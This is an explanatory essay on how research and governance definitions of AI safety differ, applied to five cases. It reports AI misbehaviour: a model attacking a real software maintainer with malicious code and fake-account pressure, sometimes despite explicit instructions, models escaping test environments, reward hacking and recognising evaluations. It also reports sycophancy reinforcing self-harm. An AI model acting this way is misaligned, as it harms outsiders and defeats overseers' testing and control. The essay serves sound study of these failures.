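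*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) applies the method to an industrial process that must stay below a maximum temperature. The controller receives a large penalty whenever the temperature enters the unsafe region. According to the survey, the limit applies to the average over many runs and does not prohibit individual violations.

Suppose each minute above the maximum adds 1 to the cost, and the limit κ is 0.01. One controller allows one minute of overheating in 1 run out of 100. Another allows 100 minutes in 1 run out of 10,000. Both have an average cost of 0.01, so both are "safe", although the second may destroy the plant.

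Many versions of the method also discount later costs. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* multiplies the cost at step t by γᵗ, where γ is at least 0 and less than 1. If γ is 0.99, an injury at step 500 counts for less than 1 per cent as much as the same injury at the start. Discounting keeps the total cost finite in runs without a fixed end, but few people outside the field would consider an injury less serious because it happened later.

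Here the designer defines harm by writing the cost function. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the cost means different things in different applications. It may simply signal that the system has entered an unsafe state, or it may vary with the distance from a boundary. The mathematics works equally well with a bad cost function, so if the designer assigns a cost to heat but none to toxic fumes, a controller that poisons people nearby can still satisfy the constraint. The method also doesn't require society to have accepted the limit κ as a tolerable level of risk.

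### Safety as a guarantee

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want stronger evidence of safety than tests can give. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also suggest that if an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That estimate is generous, because a vehicle that fails once per million miles on average has about a 37 per cent chance of completing the test without a failure. Ruling out that rate with 95 per cent confidence takes about three million failure-free miles on roads like those where the vehicle will operate.

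Their alternative, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, or some other quantitative assurance, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

One kind of guarantee has the form

P_M(the system violates S) ≤ δ,

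where M is the world model, S is the specification, P_M is the probability according to that model, and δ is the highest probability allowed. For the dosing program, M could describe how drug levels in the blood respond to a dose in patients of different weights. S could forbid toxic levels, and the verifier could try to prove that the probability of reaching one is below one in a million for every permitted patient.

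The guarantee is only as good as the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. Suppose the system provably meets the specification over n steps according to the model, and the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step. The system will then meet the specification in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 1 in 10,000, the guarantee is about 90 per cent for 1,000 steps but only 37 per cent for 10,000.

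Critics could object that the world is too complicated to model this accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that if an AI system could reliably carry out dangerous plans, that would show that accurate models are possible. This second reply is weaker, because people may be unable to read or check an accurate model inside an AI system. Yu (2026) also warns in *Towards Safe World Models* that a world model can make accurate predictions and still be unsafe, because errors in observation, memory or evaluation can lead to unsafe decisions and can persist when the system updates itself.

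The idea is easiest to apply to narrow tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and computers that nobody can log in to without the correct credentials. For more general agents, it remains mostly a plan. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still presents learned world models that can be formally analysed as a "vision", though it cites early results that support parts of that vision.

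Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the specification should encode society's criteria for risk, ideally after collective deliberation. Expressing those criteria mathematically is harder. They call "harm" a vague term with disputed edge cases and suggest the causal definition by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (Halpern is also a co-author of their paper) as one possible starting point. A simpler substitute, such as "no user complains", might track harm well in ordinary use, but a system that optimises for it could learn to discourage complaints.

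### Five differences from official definitions

Research definitions and governance frameworks tend to differ on five points, although there are exceptions on both sides.

| Question | Technical research | Governance frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| What has to be safe? | The system's behaviour | The outcome for people, property and the environment |
| Who sets the standard? | Usually the developer or designer | In principle society, through law or tolerable risk |
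| What do assessors examine? | A model, often in a test environment | A system in use, with its operators and surroundings |
| What is the evidence? | Benchmarks, simulated attacks and proofs | Incident records and inspections, as well as tests |
| Which systems matter most? | Often future, more capable ones | Mostly those already on sale or in use |

Technical researchers usually define safety by how a system behaves, which they can test before anyone is hurt, rather than by outcomes, which investigators usually learn about afterwards. A system can behave unsafely without causing harm, as when a chatbot explains how to make a poison to a user who then loses interest. Varshney and Alemzadeh are an exception because they define safety by the severity of outcomes.

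A developer's intentions can be stricter or looser than what society tolerates. A company may intend its model never to swear, though few regulators would regard swearing as a safety matter. The same company may be content for the model to collect more personal data than the law allows. The difference is smaller in practice because the Australian and American frameworks let organisations set much of their own risk tolerance. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to set it instead.

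A model's safety depends partly on how it is deployed. A dosing model, for example, is more dangerous in a ward where nobody checks its suggestions. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues include the study of *system safety*, which covers a company's procedures and incentives as well as its technology. They note that most safety failures also reflect problems in how organisations identify and address risks, yet few AI organisations have these processes audited.

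Evidence about a system's safety can come from tests or incident records. Tests can be repeated under controlled conditions, but they cover only what the tester thought of. Problems that testers did not foresee can appear in incident records, though these arrive late and depend on people reporting them. The EU requires both for high-risk systems.

*Future or present systems.* Shah and colleagues plan for a system at least as capable as the top 1 per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Bengio and colleagues also study current systems, but only general-purpose ones, so they exclude self-driving cars. Regulators treat a crash like the one in Tempe as a standard safety case, but it falls outside that research agenda. Among official sources, the American laws on catastrophic risk are an exception because they also require developers to consider harms that have not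 yet happened.

### What safety benchmarks measure

Researchers rely heavily on tests, so it matters whether a better score on a safety benchmark means a safer system. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked in *Safetywashing* whether such scores reflect anything beyond a model's general ability.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores on the same scale and used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the single combination of scores along which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, and each model's position along it was its *capabilities score*.

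They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. (This version of the formula assumes no ties.) If five models have the same order in both rankings except that two neighbours change places, ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. A value near 1 means that the more capable models also score as safer, and a negative value means that they score as less safe.

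| Benchmark | What a higher score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on overseeing advanced AI | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 79% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Less stereotyping | 29% |
| GCG | Resistance to automatically generated attacks | −28% |
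| Sycophancy | Less repetition of the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Less knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. By that standard, MT-Bench and TruthfulQA are hardly distinct from tests of general ability. Ren and colleagues found this problem in around half of the safety benchmarks they examined. A developer could therefore raise these scores by training a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice the researchers call *safetywashing*.

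The choice of metric can matter more than the topic. A well-*calibrated* model is right, for example, 70 per cent of the time when it claims 70 per cent confidence. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy across language models. Another, the root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20 per cent. The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so a model that becomes more accurate can score better without being any better calibrated.

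A property can be important even if it correlates highly with capability. A chatbot that gives fewer false answers about medicine will probably harm fewer patients, even if the improvement comes entirely from general ability. But the high correlation undermines the claim that the developer has made separate progress on safety. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good, since random numbers would also have a low correlation with capability.

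The negative results matter at least as much for defining safety. Models that were better at avoiding misconceptions also tended to know more about biological weapons, so greater capability does not simply make a model safer or more dangerous. Hendrycks, who worked on both papers, had already proposed in 2021 that safety researchers concentrate on problems they expect greater capability to worsen.

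These figures come from models available by mid-2024, some of them very small, and newer models may show a different pattern. Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and that developers regularly reassess old ones.

### Whether tests predict harm

A benchmark that measures something other than capability may still fail to predict harm. Bengio and colleagues conclude that it remains hard to predict from tests how models will behave in real settings, and they cite several kinds of failure.

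Some tests miss the harm entirely. In April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly failed to detect excessive sycophancy in GPT-4o, which then affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. Ren and colleagues had found the year before that more capable models tended to be more sycophantic, but knowing this is of little use if the tests on a particular release do not detect the sycophancy.

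Testers also cannot try everything. One large competition found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems. The worst behaviour testers find is only a lower limit on the worst a model can do, so evaluations tend to underestimate extreme risks.

A newer problem is that some models can recognise a test and change their behaviour, so a model that behaves safely during a test may not do so in ordinary use. When Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model mentioned so often that it might be under evaluation that Apollo concluded the tests could not provide reliable evidence of its alignment.

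Records of actual use can reveal problems that tests miss. Bengio and colleagues describe an analysis of posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, which found that discussion of emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported on it. They recommend field tests that start small and gradually expand, as clinical trials do. They also discuss *uplift studies*, which compare how well people perform a task with and without an AI system. These studies come closer to measuring real harm than a quiz about viruses does, but participants who plan an attack in a study don't carry it out.

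These examples show that tests can miss serious harms, but not how often. To measure that, researchers would need test scores for many systems before release, comparable rates of harm afterwards, and data on how many people used each system and for what. Such rates are hard to obtain because definitions of an incident vary and reports can be confidential.

### Aligned but harmful, misaligned but harmless so far

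If safety means that a system behaves as intended, an aligned system is safe by definition, but it may not be safe under a definition based on harm.

The simplest reason an aligned system can be unsafe is that the person it obeys may want to cause harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that misaligned AGI would pose catastrophic risks, but that aligned AGI would also create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably follows instructions is more useful to a terrorist than one that ignores them. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase this risk, although other approaches could in principle avoid the trade-off. Whether an aligned system enables misuse depends largely on whose intentions it is aligned with. A model that refuses to help the terrorist is aligned with its developer but not with that user.

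An aligned system can also cause harm through ignorance, like the agent that overloads a power line. It may also cause harm because its designers overlooked somebody, as when a delivery company asks for the fastest routes and sends heavy lorries past a school. Whether that system is aligned depends on how one interprets the company's intention. It did what the company asked, but the company would presumably not have wanted a child to be hit. Many aligned systems together can also cause harm that none would cause alone, as when every hospital's program recommends the same drug on the same morning.

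Conversely, a system can be misaligned without having harmed anyone. Bengio and colleagues describe a model that wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning, then found and exploited weaknesses in how its programming work was scored. It passed the tests without solving the problems it was set. Its designers plainly did not intend this, but cheating on a programming exercise does not injure anyone.

A misaligned system may have caused no harm because it lacks the ability or the opportunity, because it behaves well whenever it detects a test, or because it tried and failed. Shah and colleagues plan for this with two lines of defence. The first is to train the model to be aligned. The second, often called *AI control*, is to treat the model as an untrusted insider, with limited access and constant monitoring, in case the training failed.

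The two kinds of definition can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. Under Guide 51, a misaligned model is safe if the controls around it keep the risk at a tolerable level. A researcher who defines safety as alignment would still call the model unsafe, because its good record depends on those controls. The difference matters in practice when the developer gives the model more access or releases a more capable version, because the existing controls may then be too weak.

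## Five cases judged under each definition

The definitions are easiest to compare when applied to the same facts, because a system can be safe under one definition and unsafe under another. Two of the five cases below are real events from 2026. The other three have invented details to keep the figures simple.

- *A cyber test.* In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models on a hacking exercise when one of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project. The model also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.
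- *A hiring system.* An employer's software shortlists applicants by predicting whom its past managers would have hired. The predictions are accurate, but those managers favoured men. Out of 50,000 men and 50,000 equally qualified women who apply in a year, the software shortlists 10,000 men and 5,000 women.
- *A data centre.* A company runs AI models in a building that draws a steady 100 megawatts and evaporates a million cubic metres of cooling water a year. Everything works as planned.
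- *A chatbot.* On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that ChatGPT reinforces users' delusions. OpenAI answers that it has built strong protections into the product.
- *An influence campaign.* Agents of a foreign government use a chatbot to write 5,000 posts for fake accounts before an election. The chatbot writes what they ask for. OpenAI reported on the use of its chatbot for influence campaigns in October 2026.

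In the table, "counts" means that the case is a safety problem under the definition.

| Case | UK: harms from AI | OECD: incident or hazard | NIST: "safe" | Guide 51: tolerable risk | US states: catastrophic risk | Research: unintended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber test | Counts | Hazard | Open: which conditions? | Open: no tolerable level | Doesn't count on the known facts | Counts |
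| Hiring system | Counts | Incident | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count if the specification is the test |
| Data centre | Open: is the harm "from AI"? | Incident if it damages its surroundings | Open: is the environment endangered? | Open: a water permit may set a level | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Chatbot | Counts if the allegations are true | Incident if someone was harmed, otherwise a hazard | Counts if the allegations are true | Open: no tolerable level | Doesn't count | Open: what did OpenAI intend? |
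| Influence campaign | Counts | Incident if it had an effect, otherwise a hazard | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Open: whose intention? |

### The cyber test

UK AISI ran its exercise 122 times with seven models. According to its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19. To measure the most the models could do, the testers had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

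The institute and the developer each published a further account on 23 October. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes a serious incident that did no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that the model's actions in nine of its 43 runs "impacted real people and organizations". Both accounts can be right, because a maintainer who has to deal with a fake dispute has been affected but has not suffered an injury or a loss of property.

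The OECD would class this as a hazard on the institute's findings, although the institute itself calls it an incident. The deciding words in OECD's *Name it to tame it* are "could plausibly lead to", and the case easily meets that test because UK AISI judged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented success. The British definition also covers the case, because it includes preventing harm as well as dealing with it. In practice, British ministers treat such events as a safety matter. Rough reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems the same month, the government announced a new capability for responding to incidents involving AI agents.

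Under NIST's definition, the verdict depends on the phrase "under defined conditions". If these are the conditions of a commercial release, with the filters on, the test took place outside those conditions and does not show that the model is unsafe. But laboratories and official testers also use models, often with fewer restrictions than the public has. If the defined conditions include such use, a model that tries to plant malicious code endangers property, provided that "property" includes software and data.

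Guide 51 calls for a probability, a severity and a tolerable level. Nine runs in 43 is about 21 per cent, but this is a poor estimate of the probability. The runs all used one kind of task, some had faulty instructions, and they were not independent, because one agent left accounts that later agents found and used. The tolerable level is missing. UK AISI acknowledges that it judged the risk of internet access acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The original judgement was a tolerability decision of the kind Guide 51 describes, but a testing team made it on behalf of people who did not know about the test.

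The institute now wants test environments to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This remedy also fits Guide 51's definition of safety. In a sufficiently closed environment, testing Mythos 5 could meet that definition without any change to the model.

The state laws on catastrophic risk list cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight, so the model's behaviour may qualify. The harm was too small to qualify, because nobody was hurt and no property was lost. But the laws define a risk rather than an event, so a developer might still have to consider whether the same behaviour could cause more than $1 billion in damage if it targeted software that thousands of companies depend on.

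### Was the behaviour unintended?

The researchers' definition produces the clearest result of the six for the cyber test, but that result still needs some argument. UK AISI defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, "including respecting the limits it has been given". An earlier article, UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, refers to operating within "specified constraints". Yet the testers had not told the agents to avoid social engineering or to stay off the open internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. A defender of the model could argue that it broke no limit it had been given.

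Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested something close to this defence. During the original run, the model had described the maintainer as a simulated character, so its attack might have been an honest mistake. The researchers took the summary of earlier work that the model relied on to continue the task and inserted up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation without internet access.

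With all 16 statements in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers asked it directly, it mostly answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. They then added an explicit instruction not to attack, and it still continued in three of 25 runs. Those three runs may overstate how readily the model ignores orders, because in real use such an instruction would more often come from the user or the operator than from a summary. A missing instruction may help to explain what happened in July, but the first 25 runs are harder to excuse, because an honest mistake about the maintainer does not explain why the model continued when the summary corrected that mistake.

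Investigators can classify a cause differently as they learn more. OpenAI at first understood the Hugging Face event mainly as a security issue, because its models had compromised another company's platform. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion to models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The damage to Hugging Face was the same under both descriptions, so the verdict under the OECD's definition would not have changed.

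### The hiring system

If the software treated equally qualified applicants equally, men and women would each get about 7,500 of the 15,000 shortlist places. About 2,500 women a year therefore lose a place because of their sex.

The British definition includes economic harm to individuals, so the case counts, although the government left bias out of the focus of its 2023 summit. The case counts just as clearly under the OECD's definition, which covers harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of a system. Because the definition includes "use", harm can count without a malfunction. In a country that forbids sex discrimination in recruitment, the software has led to a breach of the laws that protect fundamental and labour rights.

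NIST would record the problem under fairness, not safety, unless the assessor also counts the illnesses that long unemployment can cause. Guide 51 does not count a lost opportunity as harm, so there is no risk to compare with a tolerable level, and the assessor never has to ask how much discrimination society accepts. The state laws exclude the case both because the software is not a frontier model and because it has not injured anyone.

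The research verdict depends on what "intended" refers to. The Ada Lovelace Institute counts discrimination in sifting job applications among accidental harms, which come from systems "failing, or acting in unanticipated ways". This system has not failed, because it was specified to predict the managers' choices and it does. If the employer wanted the best applicants and used past choices as a convenient substitute, the result departs from the employer's wider intention, and validation should reveal the problem. But if the employer knew about the managers' preference and was happy to continue it, the system's behaviour matches both the specification and the intention.

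The women lose the same places whether the employer was careless or prejudiced. A test based on the employer's intention would find a fault only if the employer was careless, so it is a poor way to decide whether applicants need protection.

### The data centre

A steady 100 megawatts comes to 876,000 megawatt-hours a year, about 0.2 per cent of the International Energy Agency's estimate of the electricity used by all the world's data centres in 2024. The British definition refers to harms "from AI", and its open-ended list could include environmental damage. But it leaves unclear whether the emissions should be attributed to the models or to the power station that supplies them.

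The OECD's full wording fits this case better than its short name suggests. An AI incident can be an "event, circumstance or series of events", and "circumstance" can include a condition that continues for years without an accident. Someone still has to show that the community or the environment has suffered harm, which depends on location, so the same centre running the same models could be an incident in one valley but not in another. If the million cubic metres come from a river that carries 500 million a year, the centre takes 0.2 per cent of the flow. If they come from an aquifer that refills by 800,000 cubic metres a year, the aquifer shrinks by 200,000 a year even if nobody else draws on it.

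Deciding whether something is "endangered" under NIST's definition also requires looking at local conditions. The shrinking aquifer endangers the environment and probably people's water supply. One building's carbon emissions are less likely to count as endangering people or the environment.

Guide 51 counts damage to the environment as harm, so an assessor does have a risk to judge here. If a water authority has capped how much the company may take, the assessor can compare the company's use with that cap. But the authority sets the cap to share out water, whatever the water is for, so the cap shows how much use the authority will accept, not whether the models are worth that much water.

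The state laws exclude this case because nothing on their list of model behaviours concerns cooling. The research definition excludes it for a similar reason. Cooling the building could empty the aquifer even if the models inside answered every question correctly and refused every dangerous request, so no test of their behaviour would detect the problem.

### The chatbot

The eight states sued separately in their own courts under consumer protection laws. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), their main allegation is that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, which encouraged people to trust it and spend more time with it. The states allege that it can reinforce delusional thinking, give dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourage users to harm themselves or others. They also accuse OpenAI of misleading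 consumers about ChatGPT's safety and not adequately disclosing risks it knew about.

OpenAI points to parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the company adds that "no system can be perfect" and that it will keep building safeguards. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that, according to OpenAI, teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT.

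That average is compatible with heavy use by a few teenagers. If 99 teenagers use the chatbot for ten minutes a day and one uses it for eight hours, the average is 14.7 minutes. The states' case concerns vulnerable users, who may be the heavy users that an average doesn't show.

If the allegations are true, most of the harm-based definitions cover them. The British government and the OECD both count psychological harm, and the OECD's phrase "directly or indirectly" covers harm that results when a user acts on what the chatbot wrote. Causation may be difficult to prove, because some users would have become delusional without a chatbot. Even without proof that the chatbot made a particular person worse, the OECD could still class the circumstances as a hazard. NIST's definition applies if "health" includes mental health and if the defined conditions include use by people who are already unwell.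 The conditions almost certainly include such use, because the product is so popular.

The lawsuits also bear on what "safe" means, because the states accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about safety. OpenAI's reply that no system can be perfect is consistent with Guide 51, but it does not show that the remaining risk is tolerable.

Opsahl (2026) reports in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted a recent remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the world "should accept some bad things happening" for the technology's benefits and for people's agency. Bird answered, "we refuse to accept that." Taken literally, Bird's position would rule out cars and most medicines. Altman's is closer to how engineers think about risk, but it doesn't specify how many bad things are acceptable, who would suffer them or who has the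 authority to accept them. Under Guide 51, the acceptable level of risk depends on the values of society, and neither a company nor a single attorney general can speak for those alone.

The state laws on catastrophic risk do not apply, no matter how many users were affected, because each user's illness is a separate event and encouraging a delusion is not among the listed behaviours.

The research definition leaves open whether ChatGPT's behaviour was unintended. If ChatGPT encouraged delusions, OpenAI presumably did not intend it to. But the states allege that the agreeableness behind this behaviour was a design choice. If they are right, the model behaved as its designers intended in most conversations, and the harm came from it being just as agreeable with people who needed somebody to disagree with them. Changing the model to match its designers' intentions more closely would not help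 unless the designers also changed what they wanted.

Some of the states' demands nevertheless rely on alignment. Xinhua reports that they would restrict the development of self-improving models unless the developer can demonstrate alignment with human values. Human values are a broader standard than the developer's intentions, but a court would need to know which values count and how a developer could demonstrate alignment with them.

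### The influence campaign

The British definition expressly includes deliberate harm and harm to nations, so the campaign counts. Under the OECD's definition, the classification depends on whether the posts had an effect. Suppose each of the 5,000 posts has 40 readers, and one reading in 1,000 changes a vote. The campaign would then change 200 votes, enough to decide a close local contest. An investigator can count the 200,000 readings but cannot observe the changed votes, which would make the campaign an incident rather than a hazard. Even if the fake accounts had no readers, the campaign could still be a hazard.

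The campaign falls outside NIST's definition and Guide 51 because a manipulated election does not injure anyone or damage property or the environment. It would fall within both if the posts told people to stop taking a medicine. The American state laws also leave out manipulation.

Whether the chatbot's behaviour was unintended depends on whose intention counts. It did what its user wanted, but if its developer forbids covert political campaigns, the use went against the developer's intent, and Shah and colleagues would call it misuse. A single answer may not reveal any fault. A request to translate a post about fuel prices looks the same from an honest campaign office as from a covert one, and a developer would want the model to help the honest office. The developer can detect the campaign only by looking at patterns across many accounts, so testing answers one at a time would miss it.

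### Where the verdicts divide

The British definition can cover all five cases, and on the known facts the state laws on catastrophic risk cover none of them. Neither would therefore give an official with a small staff much help in deciding which case to take up first.

If "intended" means what the operator specified, only governance definitions cover the hiring system and the data centre. Both systems do what their operators want, so a researcher looking for unintended behaviour would find none. The governance definitions also differ on the discriminatory shortlist. The OECD counts it as an incident, NIST treats it as a fairness problem, and under Guide 51 it is not harm.

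The cyber test comes closest to the opposite pattern. Any definition that requires actual harm excludes it, and it counts under others only because the British government includes prevention and the OECD has a separate category for hazards. The later simulations fit that pattern better. The model attacked a fictional maintainer on a simulated internet with no outside connection, so the run itself could not have hurt anybody. Only the research definition treats that run as a failure in its own right. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking such behaviour seriously even when a model says its surroundings are simulated, because Mythos 5 had wrongly described a real person as simulated.

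Their wider tests also show how much the research verdict depends on realistic testing. Across 100 simulated scenarios, six of eight models sometimes tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders. Newer Anthropic models did so less often, but they also recognised alignment tests more often. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from better test detection.

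Some verdicts are open because facts are missing. A court can hear evidence about what ChatGPT told a particular user, and a hydrologist can measure an aquifer. Others would stay open even with perfect information, because nobody has set the threshold they depend on. No authority has decided how often a model under test may act against outsiders, or how probable a catastrophe must be before the risk is "material". Even if a court established that a chatbot had worsened the delusions of one user in a million, an assessor using Guide 51 could not call it safe or unsafe until somebody decided whether that rate was tolerable.

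## The dispute over how broad the definition should be

A definition of AI safety also determines who counts as working on it. Someone who studies discriminatory hiring software is an AI safety researcher if the term covers every harm from AI, but if it covers only catastrophes, they belong to another field, usually called AI ethics, which has its own conferences and funders.

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for the broad definition. They think how broadly the field is defined matters because it affects what researchers read, whom they work with and which of them politicians treat as experts.

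### Three conceptions of the field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three ideas of what makes a research project part of AI safety:

- Under the *Safety Conception*, a project belongs if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems, and only then.
- The *Catastrophic Conception* limits the field, wholly or mainly, to catastrophic harms from future systems.
- The *Engineering Conception* treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. A project belongs to the extent that it applies that discipline's methods, such as identifying hazards and analysing risks, to AI.

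They believe that many researchers would accept the Safety Conception if asked, but often act on the Catastrophic one. For example, the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, gives as its main reason for existing that powerful, misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has faced. The questions in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with researchers, fit the same pattern. One is which research direction will reduce existential risk the most, which someone working on biased hiring software could hardly answer. These examples show that some people use the narrow definition, but not how common this is.

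### Explaining the field and reducing harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept of AI safety it would be best to have, whatever people mean by the term now. They judge a concept by whether it explains why typical AI safety projects belong to one field and whether using it would help to reduce harm from AI.

They argue that the Catastrophic Conception fails the first test because most technical work uses existing models. Research on resisting attacks or understanding a model's inner workings applies to small harms as well as large ones. Language models, for example, produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because their training text contained both. The Engineering Conception leaves out other central topics, such as the philosophical question of whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power. A definition broader than the Safety Conception would also fail, because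 it would include projects unrelated to reducing harm.

Hate speech and bomb-making instructions share a cause, but this is weaker evidence for a broad definition than it seems. A developer can remove an explosives manual from the training data, but contempt for a group of people may be spread across millions of ordinary sentences. Ren and colleagues also compared benchmarks and showed that some harms shrink as models improve, while others grow. That is a reason to study the growing dangers separately, though not to ignore the others. The aim of reducing harm connects work on these different problems only loosely.

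For the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, each organised around one conception of AI safety. In the first, funders choose the projects they expect to prevent the most harm, and politicians consult whoever knows most about preventing harm. The second considers only future catastrophes and the third only engineering methods, so both reject some useful projects and experts.

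They also expect the second community to exclude people unfairly. Two teams might run similar experiments on a present-day model, but only the one that links its results to future catastrophes would count as doing safety research. In practice, that would be the team that already believed in those catastrophes.

### Would a broader field choose better projects?

The first community does best partly because of how Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe it. People who can choose from every project will do at least as well as people who can choose from only some if both groups judge equally well, but adopting a broad definition does not ensure that people judge projects well.

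Suppose a committee has to choose between two projects. One would correct faults in dosing programs and prevent 20 deaths a year, and the other would slightly reduce the yearly probability of an epidemic that kills ten million people. If the reduction is one in a million, the second project prevents an average of ten deaths a year. If the reduction is one in 100,000, the project prevents 100. The committee's members can agree to judge both projects on their merits and still disagree about which is better, because nobody can measure the reduction.

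Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the worry that work on catastrophes would lose support if AI safety were defined broadly. They reply that this work would keep its priority if it deserved priority, but would no longer get it automatically. They suspect that it deserves no more priority than other work, but they give no estimate to support this.

Separate budgets can protect against bad estimates of how much harm each topic prevents, and estimates for rare catastrophes are especially likely to be bad. In another invented example, a funder has £100 million for two topics, and quadrupling the money for either topic doubles the harm it prevents. A committee believes that topic A prevents three times as much harm as topic B for the same money. If the committee is right, the best split is £90 million for A and £10 million for B, and two separate fields with £50 million each would prevent about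 11 per cent less harm. If the topics are actually equally productive, the equal split is best, and the committee's split would prevent about 11 per cent less harm.

The comparison also leaves out work outside the field. If AI safety researchers study only catastrophes while AI ethics researchers study discrimination, both harms are still studied. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, accept that separate communities can preserve lines of inquiry that a forced merger would dilute. They also warn that problems on the boundary between communities may be overlooked, and that each community may reinvent the other's tools.

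One such problem is that safeguards can conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic speech in language models have biased the models against marginalised groups. A team that measured only toxicity would have judged those methods successful. They also cite a proof that making a learning system both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone.

These conflicts are a good reason for specialists to check one another's work, but not necessarily to merge their jobs. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want AI companies to stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, but their definition doesn't require this. A hospital can have separate cardiology and psychiatry departments even though both practise medicine.

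### The case for concentrating on catastrophe

Researchers who put catastrophic risk at the centre worry about losing the ability to correct mistakes, but they do not usually argue that other harms are unimportant. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, on the danger that AI systems will surpass people at the tasks by which people keep control, which might leave humanity only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. This concern predates the field of AI safety. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that more efficient machines bring the catastrophe of machine dominance nearer.

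If Ngo is right, the loss of control would be irreversible, so researchers would have to develop defences before the danger arrived.

Events in 2026 strengthened this position. Harding and Kirk-Giannini had argued that technical work is much easier to do and assess on existing systems. Since then, OpenAI's models have broken out of a test environment and Mythos 5 has attacked a real software project, so people who study loss of control can also examine existing systems. These events also make it odd to define the field by future systems. A narrow definition now has to be based on the severity of harm, as in the American laws on catastrophic risk.

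*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the main complaint that AI safety and AI ethics researchers each make about the other field. The *distraction argument*, made against AI safety, is that work on improbable future disasters takes money, talent and attention away from present harms, which fall disproportionately on marginalised people. The *scoping argument*, made against AI ethics, is that its researchers call for "justice" or "inclusivity" without telling engineers what to change.

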